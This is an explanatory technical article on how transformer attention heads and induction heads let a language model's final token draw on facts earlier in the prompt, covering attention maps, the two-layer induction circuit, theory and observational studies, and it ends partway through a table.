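# Induction heads and attention maps: how a language model's final token looks back at facts in the prompt

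## Attention heads, attention maps and the final token

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. At each point in a text, a head mixes information from that point and from earlier ones, in proportions that depend on the text. A plot of these proportions, called an attention map, is easy to make and is a popular way of looking inside a model. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes whatever followed it last time more likely to come next. Researchers understand induction heads better than any other kind of attention head.

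A language model predicts one word at a time, making each prediction from the last position in the text. Attention maps often show a strong connection between that position and a meaningful word much earlier in the prompt. These maps alone cannot establish what the model is doing with that word, although people sometimes correctly interpret the connection as copying a pattern or joining two facts stated in the prompt.

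### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Short common words usually get one token each, and longer strings get several. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and 1776 becomes "1" and "776". Tokenizers typically attach a space to the word after it, so " Ralph" in mid-sentence can be one token while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". The examples below ignore this and count every short word as one token.

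The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. So the vector at the word "Hay" at first holds little more than the identity of that word, but twenty layers later it may hold a good deal about the words before it.

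In a language model of this type, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so it can hold nothing about the words after it. This restriction is needed because the model has to predict the next token at every position of a text during training, and a position with access to that token could copy it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at a position by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns those scores into probabilities. Every position yields a prediction of its own next token. In a prompt of *n* tokens, though, the first *n* − 1 predictions concern tokens that are already in the prompt. Only the final token's position predicts something new, and only that position has access to the whole prompt. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language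 Models*, write the output as

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = x_n^{L} W_U$$

where $x_n^L$ is the residual stream at the last position *n* after the last layer *L*, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. No other position appears on the right-hand side. A fact that the prompt states fifty tokens back can therefore affect the next word only if attention heads carry it to the final position, in one move or in several. Once the model has produced a token, that token joins the text and becomes the new final token, and the whole business starts again.

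### The attention formula, worked for one row

A layer contains several heads side by side. The original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, had eight per layer. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query (what this position matches against), a key (what other positions match against here) and a value (what this position passes on if a match succeeds). For a looking position *i* and a looked-at position *j* no later than *i*, the head then computes

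$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The head takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiplying entry by entry and adding up the products) and divides it by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors. Vaswani and colleagues write this calculation, for every position at once, as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. The head then passes the average through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*.

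For example, in the four tokens "Russ is married to", a head at "to" might compute dot products of 24, 8, 0 and 0 (invented numbers). Keys in the original transformer have 64 entries, so the head divides each dot product by 8, the square root of 64.

| Looked-at token | Dot product | Score | *e* to the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russ | 24 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 |
| is | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
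| married | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Dividing each number in the second-to-last column by the total, 24.80, gives the weight in the last column. For example, 20.09 divided by 24.80 is 0.81. The head then adds a mix of the four value vectors at "to", mostly the one from "Russ".

Without the division by 8, "Russ" would receive more than 0.999999 of the attention weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme distributions leave the softmax with almost no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the model's weights.

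Softmax also lowers the weight on every other position when one position's score rises. If the score for "married" rose from 0 to 3, the weight on "Russ" would fall from 0.81 to 0.46, even though the score for "Russ" had not changed. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head cannot attend to nothing. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads with no match attend to the first token and have no effect.

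### How to read an attention map

An attention map stacks such rows. The looking tokens run down the side and the looked-at tokens along the top. Here is a full map for the four tokens, with the worked row at the bottom and invented scores behind the others:

| Looking token | Russ | is | married | to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russ | 1.00 | | | |
| is | 0.73 | 0.27 | | |
| married | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | |
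| to | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Published maps use colour instead of numbers, with brighter or darker cells for larger weights. The upper right is empty because no position can attend to later ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, describes this as the mask making the matrix lower triangular. The only entry in the first row is always 1.00 because the first token can attend only to itself. Each row sums to 1, but the columns need not; the "Russ" column sums to 3.21. When someone says the final token "looks back" at a word, they mean there is a large weight in the bottom row, in that word's column.

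Each attention map shows one head in one layer for one text. Even the original transformer's six-layer decoder (the part that writes the output) produces 48 maps for a single passage, so anyone who shows one map has chosen it from many.

The column labels can also mislead, because they name the token at each position in the prompt, while the head works on the residual stream there, which by the middle layers may hold much other information. Luger and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. A different head had already written information about Zambia into that position, having picked it up from the name of a Zambian nonprofit earlier in the text. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight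 dropped to 0.08. So the head was responding to a mismatch between two countries rather than to the word "a".

### Where a head looks and what it moves

The formula falls into two parts, and researchers have named them. The queries and keys fix the attention weights; together they make up the QK circuit, which determines where the head looks. The values and the output matrix make up the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves from the attended position and what that does to the output. Ferrando and colleagues write the head's contribution at position *i* as

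$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* as the layer receives it, and $W_{OV}$ is the value matrix multiplied by the output matrix. The QK circuit enters only through the numbers $a_{ij}$, and everything else in the sum belongs to the OV circuit.

Elhage and colleagues stress how separate the QK and OV circuits are. Once a head attends to a token, the effect on the output depends only on that token and its attention weight, not on the position the head attends from. They show that this separation causes errors. In a model with a single attention layer, a head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" can help complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the OV circuit promotes both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They often found errors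 of this type.

An attention map shows only the QK half of a head, not the OV half. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), which proposes a redesigned attention layer, describes the attention pattern as already legible and the OV circuit as opaque, because the vector a head moves need not correspond to anything a person could name.

Many heads copy the word they attend to, as viewers of attention maps tend to assume, but others move different information. Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in one small model to be mainly copying heads, meaning that attending to a token makes the model more likely to predict that same token next. In larger models, they often saw heads that carry some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb endings.

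In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "grand" (large). They decomposed the residual stream into features, directions that each represent a recognisable concept, and found that a limited set of attention heads linked the "small" features to the "large" features. If those heads had copied the word from the prompt, the model would have answered "petit".

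### Induction heads, by their behaviour

In a text of the form [A][B] … [A], where [A] and [B] are any two tokens, an induction head makes [B] more likely as the next token. It attends from the second [A] to the [B] that followed the first one, and its OV circuit copies that token towards the output. The name comes from inductive reasoning, since [B] followed [A] before and may do so again.

In an everyday example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Here [A] is "Aunt" and [B] is "Sally". The final token, the second "Aunt", looks back at "Sally" rather than at the first "Aunt", where one might expect a search for the current word to end. Looking one token further along takes two heads in different layers, as the next section explains.

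The rule does not depend on what A and B are, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) base their definition on this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They feed the model a sequence of random tokens, then the same sequence again, and count a head as an induction head if it attends and copies in the way described. In ordinary prose, a cruder head could get the same result. It might attend to "Sally" just because names often follow "Aunt", regardless of what followed "Aunt" in this text. In a random sequence, only the repetition can help. Real heads pass this test to varying degrees, so the category has no sharp boundary, although Olsson and colleagues report a clear group of heads that score far above chance.

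### Russ, Hay and Showing

The running example from here on is the prompt "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing. In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The right answer is "Showing". The characters come from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), which uses hundreds of invented couples and birthplaces. The names were chosen to be single tokens for Llama 3, which is why the city has an odd name. A model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may simply remember "Yoko Ono" from its training text, but it can't have learned there where Russ's spouse was born, because the facts are invented.

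This is a two-hop question. The first hop goes from Russ to Hay and the second from Hay to Showing. Hay, the item that both facts share, is the bridge entity.

Plain induction does not make both hops. At the word "Russ" in the question, an induction head finds the earlier "Russ" and promotes the token that came after it, "is". If the model kept copying from there, it would produce "is married to Hay". Hay is the bridge entity, a person, but the answer should be a city. Later sections describe the mechanisms that supply the second hop.

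Small changes in wording can hide the difficulty. If the prompt ended with "Russ's spouse was born in" instead of a question, the final token would be "in". The earlier "in" is followed by "Showing", so an induction head would promote the correct answer without using Russ, Hay or the marriage. Even with the original question, a head that attended to any city name would find the right one, because the prompt contains only one city. When Balesni and colleagues tested models with the facts in the prompt, they included ten other couples with their birthplaces, in random order, which makes a correct answer much harder to reach by accident.

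### Three questions to ask of a look back

Suppose an attention map for the Russ prompt shows a bright cell in the bottom row, under "Hay". The cell shows that the head attends from the final token to "Hay", but this is less informative than it seems. "Showing" comes after both mentions of "Hay", and no position has access to later ones, so neither "Hay" position can hold information about the city. Attending to "Hay" can therefore fetch at most the bridge entity. The question's tokens come after both facts and could have collected either or both. The final token could in principle take the finished answer from the word "spouse", in which case the map would show no bright cell under "Hay" or "Showing".

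The OV circuit determines what the head moves from the tokens it attends to. From "Hay", a head might move the name itself, or only the information that the word is a name or that it is singular. The attention map would look the same in each case.

The only way to find out whether the answer depends on the look back is to intervene on the model and see if the output changes. Kamath and colleagues did this for the Aunt Sally prompt. At the position of "Sally", they removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles, but only where it fed the QK circuits of the heads involved. The model stopped completing the pattern and predicted generic aunts' names instead, so the look back mattered in that prompt. However, they had to intervene on between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads to get this effect. They attribute this to heads in later layers, which start attending when an earlier head stops.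 When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. With this kind of backup, a researcher could switch off a head that had been supplying the answer and see no change in the output.

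## Evidence from weights and theory: how an induction head finds its target

In the Aunt Sally example, the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" rather than to the first "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues worked out why by reading the weights of small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Without feed-forward layers, such a model computes everything except the attention weights by multiplication and addition, so a researcher can trace each token's contribution to the output.

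Finding the target takes two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a position where the recorded previous token matches the current token. The recorded previous token at "Sally" is "Aunt", so the induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally".

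### The circuit on five tokens

Take the sequence "Russ Hay Dan Kim Russ", after which an induction head should promote "Hay". Each of the four words gets a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1, so Russ is (1, 0, 0, 0), Hay is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Suppose that the residual stream at each position has one slot for the token itself and another, empty at first, for its predecessor. The previous-token head fills the second slot:

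| Position | Token | Predecessor slot after layer 1 | Score for the query "Russ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russ | empty | 0 |
| 2 | Hay | Russ | *b* |
| 3 | Dan | Hay | 0 |
| 4 | Kim | Dan | 0 |
| 5 | Russ | Kim | 0 |

In the second layer, the query at position 5 comes from the token slot and the keys come from the predecessor slots. The score is the dot product of the two, multiplied by a match strength *b* that the model learns. Two one-hot vectors have a dot product of 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise, so only position 2 scores anything. Softmax then gives "Hay" a weight of

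$$a_{5,2} = \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b} + 4}$$

because each of the other four positions contributes $e^0 = 1$.

| Match strength *b* | Weight on Hay | Weight on each other position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.007 |

Finally, the OV circuit copies the token slot of whatever the head attends to. At *b* = 5, the head adds 0.97 of "Hay" to the output, about 0.01 of "Russ" (which occurs twice) and 0.007 each of "Dan" and "Kim", so "Hay" becomes the model's top prediction.

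A longer text needs a stronger match. With 1,000 positions and a single match, *b* = 5 gives "Hay" a weight of only 0.13, and *b* = 10 raises it to 0.96.

The empty slot at position 1 is a simplification. The first position can attend only to itself, so a real previous-token head would record "Russ" as its own predecessor and create a false match. Elhage and colleagues avoid this by putting a special start token in front of every text.

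### What the final row leaves out

Researchers call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the output of the earlier head goes into the keys of the later one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two alternatives. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output goes into the later head's queries, which, like K-composition, changes which tokens the later head attends to. In V-composition, the output instead becomes part of the information the later head moves.

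In the induction head's map, the final token's row has a bright cell under "Hay", but the map doesn't show why the head attends there. That depends on the previous-token head, which acted at the position of "Hay". In that head's own map, the row for "Hay" seems to show only attention to the token before it. Elhage and colleagues use this example to show that a reader who takes each map separately would misjudge what the previous-token head is for, even though the induction head's map is informative because the head does predict the token it attends to.

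The basic circuit weights all matches equally. If "Russ" came before "Hay" twice and before "Dan" once, all three positions would score *b*, and with a large *b* the head would add about two thirds of "Hay" and one third of "Dan". Researchers call a head that does this a statistical induction head, because its output follows the frequencies in the prompt. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces such a circuit in a trained model. The first layer stores the current and previous states together, and the second matches them and reads out the frequencies.

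An induction head can also match more than one token. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), one trained first-layer head copies the token one step back and another copies the token two steps back. The second layer then attends most to positions whose preceding context matches the current context. This helps when a word like "the" occurs fifty times in a prompt, because a match on that word alone would be nearly useless.

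### Why one ordinary layer does not suffice

In the first layer, the key at "Hay" depends only on the word "Hay" and its position, so it doesn't record that "Russ" came before it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the token to copy and the current token share no information until an earlier layer supplies it. An induction head can't find "Hay" by position alone either, because the earlier "Russ" may be anywhere in the prompt.

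A one-layer model can still copy, but only with cruder heads, such as one that attends to "Sally" because names often follow "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues found one case that comes close to induction, in which some one-layer heads attend from the fragment "R" back to the whole word " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because the single token " Ralph" identifies both the fragment to match and the fragment to predict.

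Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the informal argument into a theorem. Their task requires the model to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer with *h* heads, embedding dimension *m* and *p* bits of precision solves this for all sequences of length *n* over an alphabet of three symbols. Then

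$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length. The model may use any functions it likes to encode each token with its position, to form queries, keys and values, and to decode the result, so adding a feed-forward step after the attention doesn't get round the bound.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice holds *k* bits and Bob holds a number *i*. After one message from Alice, Bob must name her *i*-th bit. Alice doesn't know *i*, so she has to send at least *k* bits. Now interleave Alice's bits with zeros, replace the zero just before the *i*-th bit with "?", and add another "?" at the end. With bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and *i* = 3, the sequence is

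0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The correct output at the final "?" is the token after the earlier "?", which is Alice's third bit. In a one-layer model, the attention calculation there splits into a sum over Alice's tokens and a sum over Bob's. For each head, Alice can send the weighted average of her values (*m* numbers) and the logarithm of her total weight (one number), and Bob can add his part to finish the calculation. Her message takes a number of bits proportional to *hmp*, and it must contain at least *k* bits, where *k* is about half the sequence length. The argument fails with a second layer, because the keys at Alice's positions can then depend on Bob's tokens next to them.

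Two layers can implement an induction head with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, with no feed-forward layers, and that the second layer can match by content without position information. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to matches of any fixed length. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) studies how much depth is needed for chains of several lookups, a separate issue that matters for two-hop questions.

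The theorem is less restrictive for real models than the paper's title suggests. The small models of Elhage and colleagues typically had 12 heads and 768 numbers in the residual stream. Multiplying these together at 16 bits per number gives about 147,000, far more than the bound requires for the models' maximum of 2,048 tokens. So the theorem alone does not explain why a one-layer model of this size fails to learn induction. It also concerns the standard attention layer, and a single modified layer can do induction.

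Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, trained models on character sequences with the statistics of Shakespeare, except that in each sequence a few trigger characters each had their own randomly chosen successor, which followed them every time. To predict a successor, the model had to look at what had followed the trigger earlier in that sequence. Two-layer models predicted over 99 percent of successors correctly when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95 percent when they varied. One-layer models predicted about 55 percent correctly.

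Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, found the same divide after training attention-only models on web text. They tested the models on 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens, and measured how much the repetition raised the log probability of the correct token. The gain stayed near zero throughout training in one-layer models but reached 3.46 nats in two-layer models, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by about 32.

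### The eigenvalue test for copying

Two layers can do induction, but that doesn't show that a given head does it this way. Elhage and colleagues looked directly in the weights for the two operations, matching and copying.

For copying, they multiplied the embedding, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding together:

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

This gives a table with a column for every token the head might attend to and a row for every token whose score might change. The table has about 2.5 billion entries, so they summarized it with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of *M* is a combination of tokens that *M* only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to the combination raises that combination's own scores, which is roughly what copying means.

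Here are three invented heads in a language with only two words:

| Effect of attending to Hay | Effect of attending to Dan | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Hay +2, Dan 0 | Hay 0, Dan +2 | 2 and 2 |
| Hay 0, Dan +2 | Hay +2, Dan 0 | 2 and −2 |
| Hay −1, Dan +3 | Hay −2, Dan +4 | 1 and 2 |

The head in the top row copies, and both its eigenvalues are positive. The middle head swaps the two words, and its eigenvalues cancel out. A random matrix also has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so a large majority of positive ones is unlikely to arise by chance. This test produced the count of 10 copying heads out of 12 in a one-layer model.

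The test fails in the bottom row, where both eigenvalues are positive but attending to "Hay" makes "Hay" less likely. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of each token's effect on itself (here −1 + 4 = 3), so they measure copying on average, and the average can obscure exceptions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the statistic as strong evidence rather than proof. It agreed with what they saw when they inspected the weights by hand.

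For matching, they applied the same test to the part of the QK circuit that compares the current token with the predecessor recorded by the previous-token head. All the induction heads in their two-layer model were strongly positive on both tests. They noted that this might be circular, since they had selected these heads for their large K-composition. They argued that K-composition can be large without being positive, and that the selection did not favour heads that copy.

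According to a later correction, a bug in the team's software made their measure of composition respond especially strongly to the type of link an induction head needs, so the selection was less neutral than they had thought. But the measure captured only size, so it could not have made the eigenvalues positive. The corrected figures confirm the link to the previous-token head and show that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

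### How the weights store the match

The worked example kept each token and its predecessor in separate slots. A real residual stream adds everything into one vector, so the induction head needs a way to distinguish "this is Russ" from "this came after Russ".

Bietti and colleagues explain this by treating weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors so that one member of a pair retrieves the other. To store pairs $(u_i, v_i)$, the matrix adds up their outer products (the grid of every entry of one vector times every entry of the other):

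$$W = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i u_i^{\top}$$

If the vectors $u_i$ are nearly perpendicular to each other, multiplying *W* by $u_1$ gives approximately $\alpha_1 v_1$. Random vectors with many entries are usually nearly perpendicular. For example, two random unit vectors with 512 entries typically have a dot product of around 0.04 in size.

In this account, the previous-token head passes "Russ" through its OV matrix before adding it at "Hay". The result is a new vector, nearly perpendicular to the ordinary vector for "Russ", that serves as the label "came after Russ". Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, set out the three memories that complete the circuit:

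- In the first layer's QK circuit, each position paired with the one before it.
- In the second layer's QK circuit, each token paired with its "came after" label.
- In the second layer's output matrix, each attended token paired with the direction that raises its own score.

The middle memory has an entry for each token, so a head may fail to match tokens it never had to match in training. When Bietti and colleagues used the same triggers in every training sequence, the induction head became active only for those triggers, but when the triggers varied, it became active for any repeated token. So "induction head" can describe a head that has learned a general rule or one that has memorised a short list of cases. Olsson and colleagues' test with random tokens can distinguish the two, but an attention map of one familiar phrase cannot.

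Muşat and colleagues checked how closely a trained model follows such a scheme. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with one head per layer to read a list of item–label pairs and give the label for one of the items. They then rewrote its weights as grids whose entries show how strongly one token or position responds to another. Apart from some noise, each layer showed a single diagonal line in one block of its grid. In the first layer, the line links each position to the previous one. In the second, it links each token to the same token as retrieved by the first layer. In the output, it links each retrieved token to itself.

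### The order in which the parts form

To study how training produces this structure, Muşat and colleagues simplified the model further by assuming that all weights start at zero and that the data have no preferred direction. They proved that training can then change only 19 quantities, however large the model is. Three of these make up the induction head: the strengths of the previous-token step, the match and the copying. When the researchers let only these three change, the head formed in the same way and slightly sooner.

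The parts form in the reverse of the order the model uses them. At first, attention is spread evenly over the prompt, and the average of its contents includes the right label, so copying that average to the output already helps a little. Once the output step works, the matching step can improve, because even an untrained first layer gives each label a faint trace of the item before it. This trace exists because a position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The previous-token step forms last, and quickly, since by then the rest of the circuit depends on it. Under some further assumptions, the total time grows with the square of the number of pairs. Bietti and colleagues also saw the later parts form first in their experiments.

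How a model represents position affects the last step. If each position has its own fixed vector, the model has to learn separately to link position 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on. Wang and Sato analyse a simplified training procedure and show that these links weaken in proportion to the position number, so the circuit tends to miss patterns late in a text. If the model instead represents the distance between tokens, it can learn "one step back" once and apply it everywhere.

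### From two layers to large models

The weights of a transformer with two attention-only layers can fully explain its computation. Its attention scores and outputs expand exactly into sums of terms, and a researcher can check every term. Elhage and colleagues had set aside V-composition as unimportant, and they checked this by removing its contribution from the calculation and measuring the loss, which changed little. Even so, they compare their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression, where the method is fully understood but nobody could hold all the numbers in mind.

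Adding a third layer makes the circuit less predictable. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) follows a three-layer model with one head per layer through 12 training runs that differ only in random seed. Three induction circuits compete in this model, so we can't tell from the trained model's behaviour alone which circuit produces it.

The training task can also change how induction heads find their target. Catruna and Radoi studied diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Because the model can't use a hidden token as a query, first-layer heads record each position's left and right neighbours, and induction heads match the neighbours of the gap with those of earlier or later tokens. This requires Q-composition as well as K-composition. An attention map would still show a position attending to the token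 it is about to copy.

Large language models also have feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. These layers are nonlinear, so a researcher can't simply multiply the weights through them. A feed-forward layer between the two heads could also alter the "came after Russ" label before the induction head uses it. Elhage and colleagues report that large models contain many induction heads built on K-composition with a previous-token head. The weights of a two-layer model can't establish this, and they can't explain fuzzy induction, in which a head matches tokens by meaning rather than identity. For large models, the evidence has to come from observing the heads as the model runs and from intervening on them.

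## Evidence from observation: attention maps of trained language models

Researchers can run a large language model on a text and record every attention weight. Llama-3-8B, a medium-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single prompt yields 1,024 attention maps, which are impractical to inspect one by one. To find induction heads, researchers use text that repeats itself and look for a particular shape in the maps.

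### The shifted diagonal

Take a start token followed by the words "Russ Hay Dan Russ Hay Dan". In the second half, an induction head attends from each word to the word that followed it the first time. The last three rows of its map might look like this, with invented weights:

| Looking token | start | Russ | Hay | Dan | Russ | Hay | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russ | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 | | |
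| Hay | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
| Dan | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

An induction head's large weights form a diagonal line, one column to the right of each word's earlier copy. Other heads also produce diagonals. A previous-token head's line is directly beside the main diagonal, whatever the text. A duplicate-token head attends to earlier copies of the current word, so its line is one column to the left of the induction head's, a difference that is hard to see in a plot of several hundred tokens.

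If the text stopped at the second "Russ", that word's row would be the bottom row, and the line would shrink to one bright cell in the "Hay" column. A single cell is weaker evidence than a line because a head might attend to "Hay" for many reasons, few of which would produce a whole diagonal on random words.

The prefix-matching score turns the shape into a number. For *T* random tokens given twice, the score of a head is

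$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} a_{i,\;i-T+1}$$

Position *i* is in the second copy, *i* − *T* is the same token in the first copy, and *i* − *T* + 1 is the token after that. The score is the average weight on these targets, so the head in the table scores (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80)/3 = 0.85. With *T* = 50, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, repeated 50 random tokens four times, leaving out the most and least common 4 percent of the vocabulary. They averaged each head's score over five such sequences. With four copies, a token can have up to three targets, and the score counts the attention weights on all of them. About 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30, scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98.

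The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, so Olsson and colleagues pair it with a copying score, which measures how much the head raises the attended token's logit relative to those of other tokens. Crosbie and Shutova use prefix matching alone, arguing that many irrelevant heads copy but few match prefixes. They call the heads they find "behavioural" induction heads because they have not checked the mechanism.

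An attention map can't show which mechanism produced it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second way to build an induction head. In the usual circuit, a previous-token head marks "Hay" as coming after "Russ". In the alternative, an earlier head attends from the second "Russ" to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. Both circuits produce the same shifted diagonal on the map.

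Tom Lieberum, a master's student, was one of two outside researchers whose comments were published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He applied the paper's definition of induction heads to publicly available models and found candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. When a *Harry Potter* paragraph was repeated, one head in the largest GPT-2 attended from almost every token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first.

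Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of how much of an induction head's effect the diagonal accounts for. In two-layer models, his team replaced the head's attention weights with an idealised pattern that attends only to exact matches and the first token. This preserved about 65 percent of the head's contribution to the model's predictions. Including matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percent. So even in a very small model, and with this addition, the textbook description of an induction head's map leaves out about a quarter of the head's effect. For a previous-token head, the idealised pattern recovered 99 percent.

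Luger and colleagues compute a similar score on ordinary text. They take every pair of positions in which the looked-at token follows an earlier occurrence of the looking token, and average the head's attention over those pairs:

$$\text{Induction score} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} a_{ij}, \qquad P = \{(i,j): t_{j-1} = t_i\}$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position *i*. This measures what the head does with the kind of text the model usually processes. It also gives up the protection that random tokens offer against cruder heads.

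Both scores compare tokens, so they miss matches by meaning. Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The early ones often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, in ways the induction score does not measure.

### Which earlier copy a head prefers

Heads with similar scores can behave differently when a text repeats more than once. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. They compared the attention maps of induction heads in a single layer. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A fourth also spread its attention over all the repetitions, but attended to the tokens around each target as well.

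Next they scrambled the words of the third repetition, so that it no longer helped to predict the others. Two of the four heads almost stopped attending to it.

In a harder test, Saanum and Schulz made three scrambled versions of the phrase, A, B and C, and presented each three times in mixed order, for example A, B, A, C, B, C, A, B, C. Each word had up to three successors, and only the surrounding order showed which was right. Most of the heads preferred successors from the matching version. One of them attended evenly across versions during the first three blocks and selectively after that. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the model may be learning from its prediction errors as it processes the text.

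A simpler mechanism could explain much of this. A head that matches the last two or three tokens, as some heads in small models do, would attend more to the right version without any learning. In the example order, the first two blocks also have no earlier block of the same version to attend to. The maps can't distinguish the two explanations, but they rule out a head that matches only the current word.

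### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether heads that repeat random tokens also do anything more interesting. They showed three heads from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and all three heads met their definition of an induction head. The copying score ranges from −1, for a head that raises only the logits of tokens other than the attended one, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token's logit.

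| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The test text for the literal copying head was the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, with its first few sentences repeated at the end. The head helped predict names when they recurred ("Dursley", "Potters"), the phrase "a small son", and then the repeated sentences in full. Each time, it attended to where the words had appeared earlier.

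The translation head received a sentence about a large temple in English, then French, then German. Its map again shows a line off the main diagonal, but the line is not straight, because the languages order their words differently and split them into different numbers of tokens. At each word, the head attends to the word in an earlier language whose meaning should come next. The head does not always directly raise the probability of the right translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further, which would fit its low copying score.

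For the pattern-matching head, they made up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2". The label depends on the two categories:

| | Animal | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 2 | 3 |

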